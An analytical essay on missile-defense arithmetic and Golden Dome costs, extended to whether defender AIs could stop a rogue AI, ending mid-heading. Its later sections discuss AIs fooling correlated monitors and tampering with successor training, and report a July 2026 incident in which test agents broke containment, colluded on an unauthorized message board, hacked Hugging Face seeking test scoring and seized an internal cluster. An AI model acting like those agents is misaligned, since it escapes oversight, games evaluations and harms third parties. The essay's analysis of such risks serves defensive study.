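M is the number of missiles in the attack, and R is the Earth's radius. The satellites spread over a band between latitudes L north and L south, where L is the highest latitude to defend. The band's area is 4πR² sin L. Each satellite's interceptor flies at speed v for time t and can reach a circle of area π(r + vt)², where r is the radius of the launch area. Dividing the first area by the second gives the number of satellites in orbit for every one in range.

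North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds. By Wright's timings, the defense needs about 30 seconds to detect such a missile and 15 more to estimate where to meet it, and the interceptor has to hit it at least five seconds before burnout. That leaves 120 seconds for the interceptor to reach the missile. At 4 km/s it can cover 480 km in that time, so the defender needs about 480 interceptors in orbit for each one in range. Taking two shots at each of ten missiles would require about 9,600 in orbit.

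This estimate is generous because it assumes interceptors reach full speed instantly. The American Physical Society estimates that defending against one solid-fuel North Korean missile would take about 1,600 interceptors, and defending against ten would take about 16,000.

The Union of Concerned Scientists cites about 40,000 interceptors, and the time allowed for a human decision probably explains most of the difference between that figure and 16,000. If commanders take 30 seconds to confirm the threat, an interceptor has 90 seconds to reach its target instead of 120. The number needed in orbit is inversely proportional to the square of the distance each one can cover, so 16,000 becomes about 28,000. It passes 30,000 if the interceptor also needs time to accelerate.

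The table gives the results of Lair and colleagues for interceptors that fly at 4 km/s, with one shot at each missile.

| Target | Missiles in the attack | Latest interception, after launch | Interceptors needed if fired 15 s after launch | If fired after 30 s | If fired after 45 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One North Korean base, with hypothetical fast-burn missiles | 4 | 100 s | 3,830 | 5,646 | 9,141 |
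| China's silo field at Hami | 110 | 190 s | 22,985 | 27,319 | 33,007 |
| A Russian field of Sarmat missiles | 34 | 345 s | 2,420 | 2,646 | 2,906 |

The Russian figure looks low because it allows interception up to 100 seconds after burnout. By then the missile may have released most of its warheads. Canavan and Teller's original estimate had the same weakness. It allowed 600 seconds to intercept the Soviet SS-18, whose engines burned for only about 245 to 264 seconds. By 595 seconds, the missile would have released nine of its ten warheads.

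Faster interceptors reduce the number of satellites but make each one much heavier. Against the Hami field, with 30 seconds before firing, the defense would need only 7,094 interceptors if they flew at 8 km/s. But each satellite would weigh 5,420 kg instead of 715 kg, and deploying the constellation would cost $171 billion instead of $118 billion. Both totals assume that each interceptor costs $1.3 million before launch, a price Lair and colleagues consider unlikely.

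### What a light interceptor can't do

In March 2025, the American defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed a much cheaper system called Brilliant Swarms. It would cost $25 billion and consist of up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kg each. Wright checked whether satellites this light could reach a missile during its boost phase.

He starts with the kill vehicle, which would weigh about 30 kg without fuel. Because a boosting missile keeps accelerating and may swerve, the kill vehicle must be able to change its velocity by about 2.5 km/s. The fuel and tanks for that bring its weight to 95 kg, already more than Booz Allen's whole satellite. A version for boost-phase interception alone could omit some infrared equipment and save about 3 kg before fuel, but would still weigh more than 80 kg with fuel.

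The kill vehicle also needs a booster to carry it out of orbit toward the missile. The rocket equation shows why speed is so expensive:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(speed gained ÷ exhaust speed)

Doubling the speed an interceptor must gain squares the ratio of its fueled mass to its empty mass. The satellite also needs a "lifejacket," which powers and shields the interceptor until launch, and Wright adds 40 percent to the mass for this.

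He assumes a missile that burns for three minutes and satellites 300 km up, arranged to defend everywhere above 25 degrees latitude. The table gives the satellite mass this would require.

| Arrangement of 2,000 satellites | Distance an interceptor must cover | Mass if fired after 45 s | Mass if fired after 75 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of five, as Booz Allen described | 955 km | 19,900 kg | Can't arrive in time |
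| Spread evenly along each orbit | 510 km | 855 kg | 2,490 kg |

The top right-hand entry is easy to check. Wright allows an acceleration of 15 times gravity, and even an interceptor that accelerated at that rate for the whole 100 seconds would cover only 735 km.

The even arrangement needs much lighter satellites, but over most of the sky only one or two interceptors could reach a given missile. Putting five at each position, to cope with several missiles at once, would take 10,000 satellites.

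Wright also considers 240-kg satellites, three times as heavy as the heaviest that Booz Allen proposed. Even if they were spread evenly and fired without a pause for a decision, they would cover only 23% of the sky at a latitude of 45 degrees. Their orbits are predictable, so an attacker could wait for a gap and launch through it. Closing the gaps would take about 14,000 satellites.

He is a longtime critic of midcourse defense, but several of his assumptions favor the defender. For example, earlier studies put the lifejacket at about 50 percent of the interceptor's weight. The main uncertainty is the design, since Booz Allen has said details may change and other companies have published little about theirs. A new design could use lighter parts, but the interceptor would still have to cover the distance before burnout.

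Light satellites could still attack warheads in midcourse, where they would have more time. But they would face the same decoys as GMD, and if they struck early, they would have less time to observe the decoys.

### How attackers could respond in space

The attacker's most effective response is a faster-burning rocket. Lair and colleagues cite an estimate by Richard Garwin that a missile with a 100-second burn would need to weigh only 5 percent more than a slower one. They also cite a report to SDI's Fletcher panel that the burn could be cut to 60 seconds while reducing the payload by less than a fifth. If the defense fires 45 seconds after launch, an interceptor has ten seconds to reach a missile with a 60-second burn. Accelerating at 15 times gravity, it would travel about 7 km in that time.

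North Korea may not be able to build such missiles yet, and China would have to replace or modify the missiles in hundreds of new silos. That would take years, but so would putting thousands of interceptors into orbit.

An attacker can also launch cheap, unarmed rockets alongside its missiles. These cost more than balloons, but a defense that fires within seconds has little time to tell them from the real missiles. Lair and colleagues point out that such a system might even fire at a peaceful space launch. If commanders wait longer to avoid that, they need more satellites.

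Multiple warheads make the timing even harder. In 2017 Russia tested a design that gives each warhead its own small motor, instead of releasing them one by one from a bus. The warheads can then separate soon after burnout, so an interceptor that arrives late would hit only one of them.

The satellites are also targets. A 1990 study by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles at a cost advantage to the attacker of about 40 to 1. The anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have since tested are probably much more expensive than the weapons in the study, so the real advantage may be smaller. In February 2026, North Korea announced plans for "special assets" to attack satellites. Lair and colleagues suspect these may be nuclear-armed, since a nuclear weapon doesn't need a direct hit.

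A defender could give the satellites decoys, armor or extra fuel for maneuvering. All three add weight and cost, and Wright doubts that a large satellite could outmaneuver a small homing weapon.

### How many terminal batteries would cover the United States?

If decoys can't be sorted in space, the defender could cover the country with terminal batteries instead. THAAD has the longest reach of the American terminal systems, with an interceptor range of 150 to 200 kilometers. A circle of that radius covers about 71,000 to 126,000 square kilometers, so covering the 48 contiguous states would take at least 65 to 115 batteries, even if their areas didn't overlap.

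At 48 interceptors each, these batteries would need about 3,100 to 5,500 interceptors in total. The United States had fewer than 300 in late July 2026. Even at the planned rate of 400 a year, building them would take roughly 8 to 14 years. Each battery would also need a radar, and those are scarce.

This is the optimistic estimate, because we can't infer from THAAD's range how much ground it can protect from an ICBM warhead, which is much faster than the missiles it was built to stop. If the defender waits for the air to expose narrow, heavy decoys, the earlier estimate of more than 11,000 sites applies.

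Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* describes a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) design for national missile defense with 35 regional sites, which would use THAAD, Patriot and the Navy's SM-6 interceptors. Thirty-five circles with a radius of 200 km would cover just over half of the 48 contiguous states, so THAAD alone couldn't protect the whole country if it were based only at those sites.

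Coverage is also a poor measure of how strong the defense is at any one place. An attacker can send every missile to the same city while most of the interceptors are hundreds of kilometers away. A battery with 48 interceptors that fires four at each object can engage only 12 objects.

### The two prices of Golden Dome

Golden Dome combines most of these remedies. President Trump's 2025 order called for interceptors in space and more defenses on the ground. He first put the program's cost at $175 billion, and the Pentagon has since raised the estimate to $185 billion. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that broadly matches the order.

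Most of the difference comes from space-based interceptors. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, CBO assumes 7,800 of them, enough to engage ten ICBMs at once. If two are fired at each missile, the system needs 390 interceptors in orbit for every one in range. Each costs $22 million and lasts about five years, so the Pentagon would have to buy some 30,000 over 20 years. Buying and operating them accounts for $743 billion of the total.

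Launch costs have fallen dramatically since the 1980s, and supporters hope this has changed the economics of space-based interceptors. C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) describes earlier estimates of $264 billion to $831 billion for much smaller constellations, based on launch prices of about $10,000 per pound. Launch made up roughly 40 percent of those totals. CBO's new estimate assumes $500 per kilogram, about one forty-fourth as much, and launch makes up less than 5 percent of the total, so even free launches would barely reduce it.

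General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, replied that CBO "is not estimating what I'm building," according to the Atlantic Council. He may well be right, because the Pentagon has kept the design secret and CBO had to devise its own from the president's order. CBO also says that the Pentagon's figure seems to cover fewer years and may leave out spending from other budgets.

Secrecy makes it impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from a smaller system and how much from different accounting. But dropping the space interceptors from CBO's design wouldn't close the gap, because the rest would still cost about $450 billion, more than twice the Pentagon's figure.

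CBO's numbers also give a rough cost-exchange ratio. If the constellation has to grow in proportion to the number of missiles launched together from one area, each additional missile requires 780 more satellites, which cost about $17 billion at $22 million each. The attacker would have the advantage if another ICBM cost it less than that. If the satellites cost $1.3 million each, the threshold would still be about $1 billion.

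### A few missiles, or all of Russia's and China's?

Much of the argument over Golden Dome mixes up two goals. One is to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of such a defense for the foreseeable future. They led the American Physical Society's study, so their agreement with it isn't independent support. But CBO also says that Russia or China could overwhelm the system CBO assumed with the forces each already has.

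The other goal is to stop a small attack. Lamb and Grego report that Golden Dome's leaders now plan to focus first on a strike against American leaders or an attack by a country such as North Korea. They also list several small attacks from an Atlantic Council report that argues for a limited defense. The table adds the number of warheads that would get past the 180 midcourse interceptors in CBO's design, assuming no decoys, up to four shots per warhead and a hit probability of 0.55 per shot.

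| Attack | Missiles | Warheads | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch | 1 | 5–10 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Full North Korean attack | 20 | 40, if each carries two | 1.6 |
| Limited Russian or Chinese strike to coerce the United States | 12 | 60 | 5.5 |
| Unauthorized launch by a Russian submarine | 16 | About 100 | 25 |

These results support the case for a limited defense, which might also discourage blackmail. Instead of threatening to fire one or two missiles, an enemy would have to threaten a much larger attack, which would carry a greater risk of full retaliation.

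But the figures hold only if the attacker uses no decoys, and Lamb and Grego expect sophisticated countermeasures in such attacks. A limited defense can also provoke the larger powers. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, argues that Golden Dome may offer some protection against rogue states but could upset the balance with stronger ones unless the United States shows restraint.

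An accidental launch is the most favorable case for the defender, because nobody has planned a salvo or timed the launch for a gap between satellites. Even then, the missile may carry countermeasures built to defeat American defenses.

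## Which regime would defender AIs face against a rogue AI?

A common hope is that other AI systems will stop a rogue one. People often credit the computer scientist Yann LeCun with the short version, that "good AI" will stop "bad AI." If most AI systems behave well, they should have more computing power, money and human help than a rogue AI, and so should be able to contain it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use the same general model for missile attacks and software attacks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites their result for missiles and suggests that some AI capabilities may favor the attacker too. But nobody seems to have asked whether defender AIs would face the terminal or the midcourse regime, and no specialist in either field has checked the comparison below.

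### What happens when both sides spend more?

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how a contest changes when attacker and defender both increase their efforts. For software, they imagine a program with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, each at random. As long as neither side has found them all:

flaws that only the attacker knows = A × (N − D) ÷ N

For missiles, they use a warship that defends itself with interceptors:

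missiles that hit = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)

Here A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. The table assumes 100 flaws, two interceptors per missile, P = 0.55 and Q = 1.

| Flaws found by each side, or missiles fired | Flaws that only the attacker knows | Missiles that hit the ship |
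|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 90 | 9 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

More effort helps the software attacker at first. But the software has a finite number of flaws, and once the defender has found most of them, the attacker has little left to exploit. The ship's defense never reaches a similar point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the ship could surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They are less sure about swarms of drones, which can hover and engage several targets in turn.

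Their missile example is terminal defense, which has a better combat record than midcourse defense. It stops 80 percent of the missiles whatever the size of the attack, but it scales badly because the number of hits still grows with the attack. So a defender can survive a contest that scales in the attacker's favor, if the ship can withstand the hits.

The software result assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Real programs change constantly, and AI now writes much of the code, so the model supports optimism only if defender AIs find flaws faster than programmers, human or AI, create them. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

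### Armor or hunters?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the best-known case for defensive technology. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that year. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone by releasing a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this story while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

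He estimates that better air would cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplying these gives a factor of 18, which assumes that the three measures work independently. He allows a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a factor of 18 would just about stop it, but a factor of 10 would not.

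In computer security, Buterin expects software developers to end up ahead of attackers because they can use the best flaw-finding AI before they release a program. He admits this is more optimistic than most expert opinion. Part of his evidence is a trend in bug rates from an AI-generated survey, which is weak support for such a large claim.

Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves." A system that hunts down threats needs wide surveillance and central control, and a powerful AI could seize it and use it against people.

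*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND, studies defender AIs that would hunt a rogue AI. It assumes that the rogue AI has already spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. It considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and quickly.

Two of the possible responses to a rogue AI attack the equipment it uses. Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground, but covering the contiguous United States with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings might shield the computers anyway, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. Shutting down the internet would also hinder the people trying to respond, and a capable AI might find other routes.

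The remaining option is AI built to fight the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A hunter/killer AI would look for and delete rogue copies. Vermeer thinks it may need so much independence to beat an adaptable opponent that people can't keep control of it. Its main advantage is that people could give it whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI might have to piece together computing power from machines it had broken into. He considers AI tools more promising than the other two options but still highly speculative, and concludes that prevention is essential.

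Buterin and Vermeer disagree less than they seem to, because in missile terms Buterin is mostly describing point defense and Vermeer is mostly describing area defense. Buterin wants to protect particular people, buildings and programs before an attack. Vermeer asks whether anyone could clear the whole world of a rogue AI afterward, and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data center.

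### Four contests

The missile cases suggested that the phase of flight matters less than conditions such as how easily an attacker can make convincing decoys, how large an area must be defended, and how many attacks can get through before the damage is unacceptable. The table applies six similar questions to four possible contests with a rogue AI. The answers are judgments, and several could change as the technology does.

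| Question | Guarding one server | Finding a rogue copy among legitimate agents | Stopping a biological attack | Countering mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker cheaply imitate or hide the threat? | It can hide its approach, but not so easily the forbidden action | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Is there a small place the threat must pass through? | Yes, the server's own controls | No | Suppliers and laboratories, then indoor air if the disease is airborne | Few, apart from key decision-makers |
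| Is one failure bearable? | Usually, with good backups | Perhaps not, because one copy can make more | Often not | Usually, unless the person has great power |
| Who pays less at the margin? | Unclear, possibly the defender | Probably the attacker | Probably the attacker | Probably the attacker |
| How much time is there? | Seconds to minutes | Days to years, with no clear start | Days to weeks | Weeks to years |
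| Can the defender practice on real attacks? | Yes, constantly | Rarely | Mainly on natural outbreaks | Yes, on scams and propaganda |

Guarding a server comes closest to terminal defense. An intruder can pose as a customer, an employee or another program, but to do harm it eventually has to read, change or delete something, and the defender can put controls on those actions. For example, a payment server can refuse any large transfer that lacks approval from two separate people, whoever asks for it.

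The defender can also practice. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes keeping attacking agents in a closed environment, where they find flaws and prove that the flaws can be exploited. Developers would turn each discovery into a suggested patch and a test that shows whether the flaw has come back. Practice attacks would then be much more varied than GMD's flight tests, though their value depends on keeping the attacking agents contained.

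The defender's main weakness is lack of time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "flash attacks" that finish before a human can respond, and notes that many organizations struggle even with basic security. A defender AI can match that speed, but only where someone has installed it and given it permission to act.

Finding one rogue copy among legitimate agents looks much more like midcourse defense. North Korea would have to build balloons that resemble a warhead, whereas a rogue copy may run the same software as millions of legitimate ones, which would make them perfect decoys that it doesn't have to build.

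Suppose 100 of a million agents are rogue copies, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 95 rogue copies and about 10,000 other agents, so fewer than one flagged agent in 100 is rogue. Unlike GMD, the defender can pause all the flagged agents and inspect them, which takes far fewer resources than firing four interceptors at each. The five missed copies are the bigger problem, because if they double every day, there will be more than 100 again within five days.

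A biological attack has features of both regimes. Before release, as in midcourse defense, the defender must find a few dangerous orders or experiments among a great many harmless ones. After release, Buterin's filters and lamps work like terminal defense, close to the people they protect, but the infections they fail to prevent may be too many to tolerate because each can cause more. Early detection helps a lot. If infections double every three days, finding the outbreak at 1,000 cases instead of a million gives the defender about another month to respond.

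The armor also has to cover enough of the places where people infect each other. If f is the share of transmission that takes place where all of Buterin's measures work:

new infections per case = R₀ × (1 − f + f ÷ 18)

R₀ is the average number of people each case infects without any protection. The outbreak shrinks once f passes 71% if R₀ is 3, but f has to reach about 99% if R₀ is 15. A partial defense could therefore stop a moderately contagious disease but fail against one that an attacker designed to spread as easily as measles.

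Defenders may not find treatments in time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that even a very capable protein-predicting AI might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but the report describes as open the wider question of how to steer the balance between attackers and defenders.

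In mass persuasion, the defender can't even define exactly which messages count as warheads, because a rogue AI could mislead people with selectively chosen true statements, and honest advocates do that too. Buterin would give each person an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them and checks what they read. If there isn't time to equip everyone, he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and others who make important decisions. This resembles the defense of missile silos, where protecting a few well-chosen targets is enough, except that the most important people, such as the president, are publicly known.

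### What could play the part of air drag?

Air drag helps the defender because the attacker can't turn it off and because it slows a balloon much more than a warhead. A substitute for defender AIs would have to be just as hard to avoid and affect harmful and harmless activity differently. Most candidates meet only the first condition.

Computing power is hard to fake. An AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. Running it requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus the electricity to power them. Sending a copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours.

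But legitimate agents need chips and connections too. Checking for chips that nobody can account for might expose a copy on stolen hardware, but it wouldn't expose one that rented a server with stolen money or one running inside the company that built it. Better software also reduces the computing power needed for a given ability. If the memory requirement halved every year, the same model would fit on one chip within four years.

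Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of intercontinental internet traffic, so they might serve as a checkpoint. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most of the internet's traffic. But that would stop ordinary traffic along with the rogue AI's, so it is more like closing an airspace to all flights than telling warheads from decoys.

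Credentials are better at separating what is permitted from what is forbidden, though they protect much less against theft and insiders than against forgery. A program that tried a trillion 128-bit digital keys every second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all, so no rogue AI will guess one. But it might steal a key or trick someone into using it, and an AI that already works for a company may have a valid key from the start.

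The need for physical materials is an obstacle to a biological attack, because an AI can design a virus on a computer but someone or something must still make it. However, many of the ingredients and much of the equipment have ordinary medical and research uses, and the attacker may need to make only a small amount, since the virus multiplies in the people it infects. The obstacle therefore helps defenders only before the virus is released, like the chance to hit a missile before it releases its decoys.

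Treating indoor air may be the closest match to air drag. Filters and ultraviolet lamps don't need to recognize a virus, so a new genetic sequence doesn't help it evade them. To infect someone through the air of a protected room, the virus has to travel through air that the equipment is treating. This protection is reliable against airborne disease but does nothing about germs that spread by mosquito bites or food.

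Defenders have no comparable filter for persuasion. Requiring proof that an account belongs to a real person would limit the number of fake accounts, but the rogue AI could pay or persuade real people to repeat its message.

### The best case for each regime

The optimistic case is that a rogue AI would have to take many steps before it could take over, and any of them could expose it. It might need to copy itself, earn money, break into other systems, recruit helpers and obtain materials. If this took 20 steps, each with a 10% chance of exposing it, it would get through all of them undetected only 12% of the time. This reverses the usual argument that the attacker needs to find just one weakness, since defenders need to detect only one step. Like layered missile defense, though, this works only if the chances are largely independent and someone acts on the warning. The chances may not be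 independent, because an AI that has learned to fool one monitor may be able to fool the others.

Buterin adds that the defense doesn't have to be perfect. A rogue AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it. This assumes that the AI cares about its future and judges the risk accurately.

Some optimists also rely on history. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, a blog post, argues that war settles on a handful of good methods, so eventually nobody has much reason to expect to win a fair fight. A related argument is that new technology rarely upsets the balance between offense and defense, because deaths from war show no long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. For example, governments that fear each other's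 weapons may avoid war even if attack is easy.

The pessimistic case is that a single gap in the defenses could be fatal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defensive technology will be enough, because it would have to work in every relevant domain. If the defenses in four domains each had an independent 95% chance of holding, all four would hold only 81% of the time. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post that proposes defenses for computers, biology and infrastructure, similarly concludes that an AI can break the whole defense by winning in any one domain sufficient for takeover.

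The answer depends on whether the attacker needs to win in one domain or in several. If it had to win in all four, even independent defenses with a 50% chance of holding in each would stop it 94% of the time. But Buterin's preconditions suggest that the domains are linked in a way that helps the attacker. His biological defenses work only if the AI can't immediately hack them, doesn't control the authorities who run them, and hasn't persuaded the public that they are unnecessary.

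A rogue AI might also use methods that defenders can't. Max Ra, commenting on the researcher Steven Byrnes's introduction to AI safety, posted a passage, apparently by Byrnes, which says that an out-of-control AI can steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics or blackouts. It also doesn't need different groups of people to agree. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that a defender AI must obey the law, because the people who control it would be liable for what it did. Governments could change the law in an emergency, but probably not within a few hours.

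*Michael Thiessen's shortform* argues that even point defense would grow into area defense. An AI guarding a house can't just wait for an intruder, because another AI could cut off its power or burn out its processor with a laser. To be safe, it would have to watch and control a huge area around the house, perhaps the whole world. The argument goes too far, because a generator and a thick wall would protect the AI from many such attacks without it having to control the neighborhood. But the problem is real for any defense that depends on power lines, networks or suppliers outside its control.

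Much also depends on how far ahead the rogue AI is. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that steady exponential growth keeps the ratio of power between AIs constant, while faster-than-exponential growth widens the gap. If AI capability doubles every four months, a rogue AI with a three-month lead is 1.7 times as capable as the defender. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable, and the defender could lose even if it met every other condition.

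### Where the comparison breaks

An interceptor can destroy at most one missile and can't be reused, while a software patch can protect every computer that runs the same program. If finding and testing a fix costs $1 million and ten million machines install it, the fix costs ten cents per machine and keeps working. Missile defense has no comparable way to lower the defender's costs relative to the attacker's. But until the patch arrives, the attacker has the same advantage, because one working attack can be used on every machine with the flaw. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, and many owners install patches late.

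Another difference is that a defender AI could change sides, which an interceptor can't do. *AI Integrity* (2026), which examines hidden loyalties in AI systems, warns that a misaligned AI might tamper with the training of its successor to pass on its own goals. It judges that current models probably can't do this, but that models may be able to in the near future. AI companies already use their models to write code, so the models have the opportunity. Kokotajlo raises a related problem in the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. He challenges Buterin to write a scenario in which misaligned AIs have won the trust of political and corporate leaders and still can't take over. He predicts that Buterin would struggle to explain how people build the tools that are supposed to resist the AI's persuasion.

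Even loyal defender AIs may fail together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that monitors built on the same underlying model share a blind spot. If N monitors each make errors of the same size, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two:

equivalent number of independent monitors = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × r]

If monitors have a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, averaging 1,000 of them is no better than averaging ten independent ones. The paper concludes that defensive AI helps most where harm is reversible, and that the attacker has the advantage in rare, system-wide failures unless defenders concentrate on prevention. Missile interceptors can also share a design flaw, but their enemy can't secretly study an identical copy of them, as a rogue AI might be able to do if it came from the same model as the defenders.

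Unlike a Patriot interceptor, which can't destroy a city, an AI that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Developers can limit this by giving defenders access first, but that works only while attackers have no comparable AI.

Finally, a missile launch is hard to miss, and the attacker's target is usually clear soon afterward. A rogue AI could wait for years, choose the least protected domain and begin without any visible launch. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack, and identifying the attacker became one of their main needs. RAND's script had them wait about a week of game time before learning that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, so the delay doesn't show how long identification would really take. But a defender AI that can stop an attack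 in seconds might still spend days not knowing what it is fighting or how many copies remain.

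## What do recent AI incidents and cyber tests show?

Two companies faced this problem on a small scale in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and fought it without knowing who was behind it. It took OpenAI about another week to find out that the attackers were its own agents.

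The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents shared an unauthorized message board anyway. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

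The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, and took no payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, supplied the records and could redact the report. They had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The message count comes from a copy of the board and should be more reliable than the findings about what the agents under investigation were trying to do.

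### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

The agents first got into the systems that serve Hugging Face's customers on Saturday, July 11. Their last action that the company could recover was on July 13, according to its timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The intrusion therefore lasted about two days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, dates the detection only to "earlier this week."

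It isn't clear how much the defenders helped end the intrusion. Hugging Face describes a counter-intervention to stop it, but Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on July 12, and they couldn't determine why.

Hugging Face does deserve credit for noticing. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it says that connections between several alerts exposed the attack. A post from SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, explains why the connections mattered: the agents' early probes each looked too minor for anyone to escalate. Together, weak signals can still make a strong case:

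odds of an attack after n signals = odds beforehand × Lⁿ

L is how many times more likely each signal is during an attack than on an ordinary day. Suppose L is 3 and the odds of an attack before any signal are 1 to 10,000. One signal raises the odds only to 3 to 10,000, but ten independent signals raise them to about 6 to 1. An extra probe, like an extra decoy in missile defense, gives the defender one more thing to deal with, but unlike the decoy it also adds evidence that an attack is under way.

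The agents also benefited from making many attempts. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed. But if each action had a hypothetical 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a way in, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of the 17,600 succeeded. This calculation ignores that the real agents learned from their failures.

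The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. But the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem related to the test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The agents' narrow aim probably limited the damage more than the defense did. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Either way, they had no reason to destroy anything. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agents had run every destructive cloud command as a simulation, which reports what the command would do without doing it.

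### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know how significant this was |
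| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of a shared software server | OpenAI took the server offline, closed the flaw it had found and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

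The June 27 alert shows how a defense can detect a threat and still fail to stop it. The monitoring tool flagged real misconduct, and the responders traced it to the right test and saw that the agents were using a message board. But models in ExploitGym are told to hack software, so hacking inside the research network had an innocent explanation. This may be why the staff on call thought they could leave the test running. A missile defense would fail in a similar way if its sensors picked up a warhead but its operators took it for something harmless.

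Despite the repairs after July 5, the agents were back on the internet by July 8, using a different flaw that nobody had known about. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, the defender has the advantage once it has found most of the flaws, and OpenAI clearly hadn't reached that point with this server. OpenAI reported the flaws to the server software's developer and worked with it to check the patches. The patches came too late for Hugging Face but should benefit other users of the software.

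After the attack on Hugging Face, agents turned back to OpenAI's network. They gained administrator control of a research cluster on July 19, the day the final alert went off. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Tracing the attack took nine days from the first entry and depended on records from both companies.

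OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. That is plausible, since the company left those safeguards out of the test. But METR and Redwood's investigation didn't cover how well the safeguards work, so the only support for the claim is OpenAI's own statement.

### One agent in an Australian health portal

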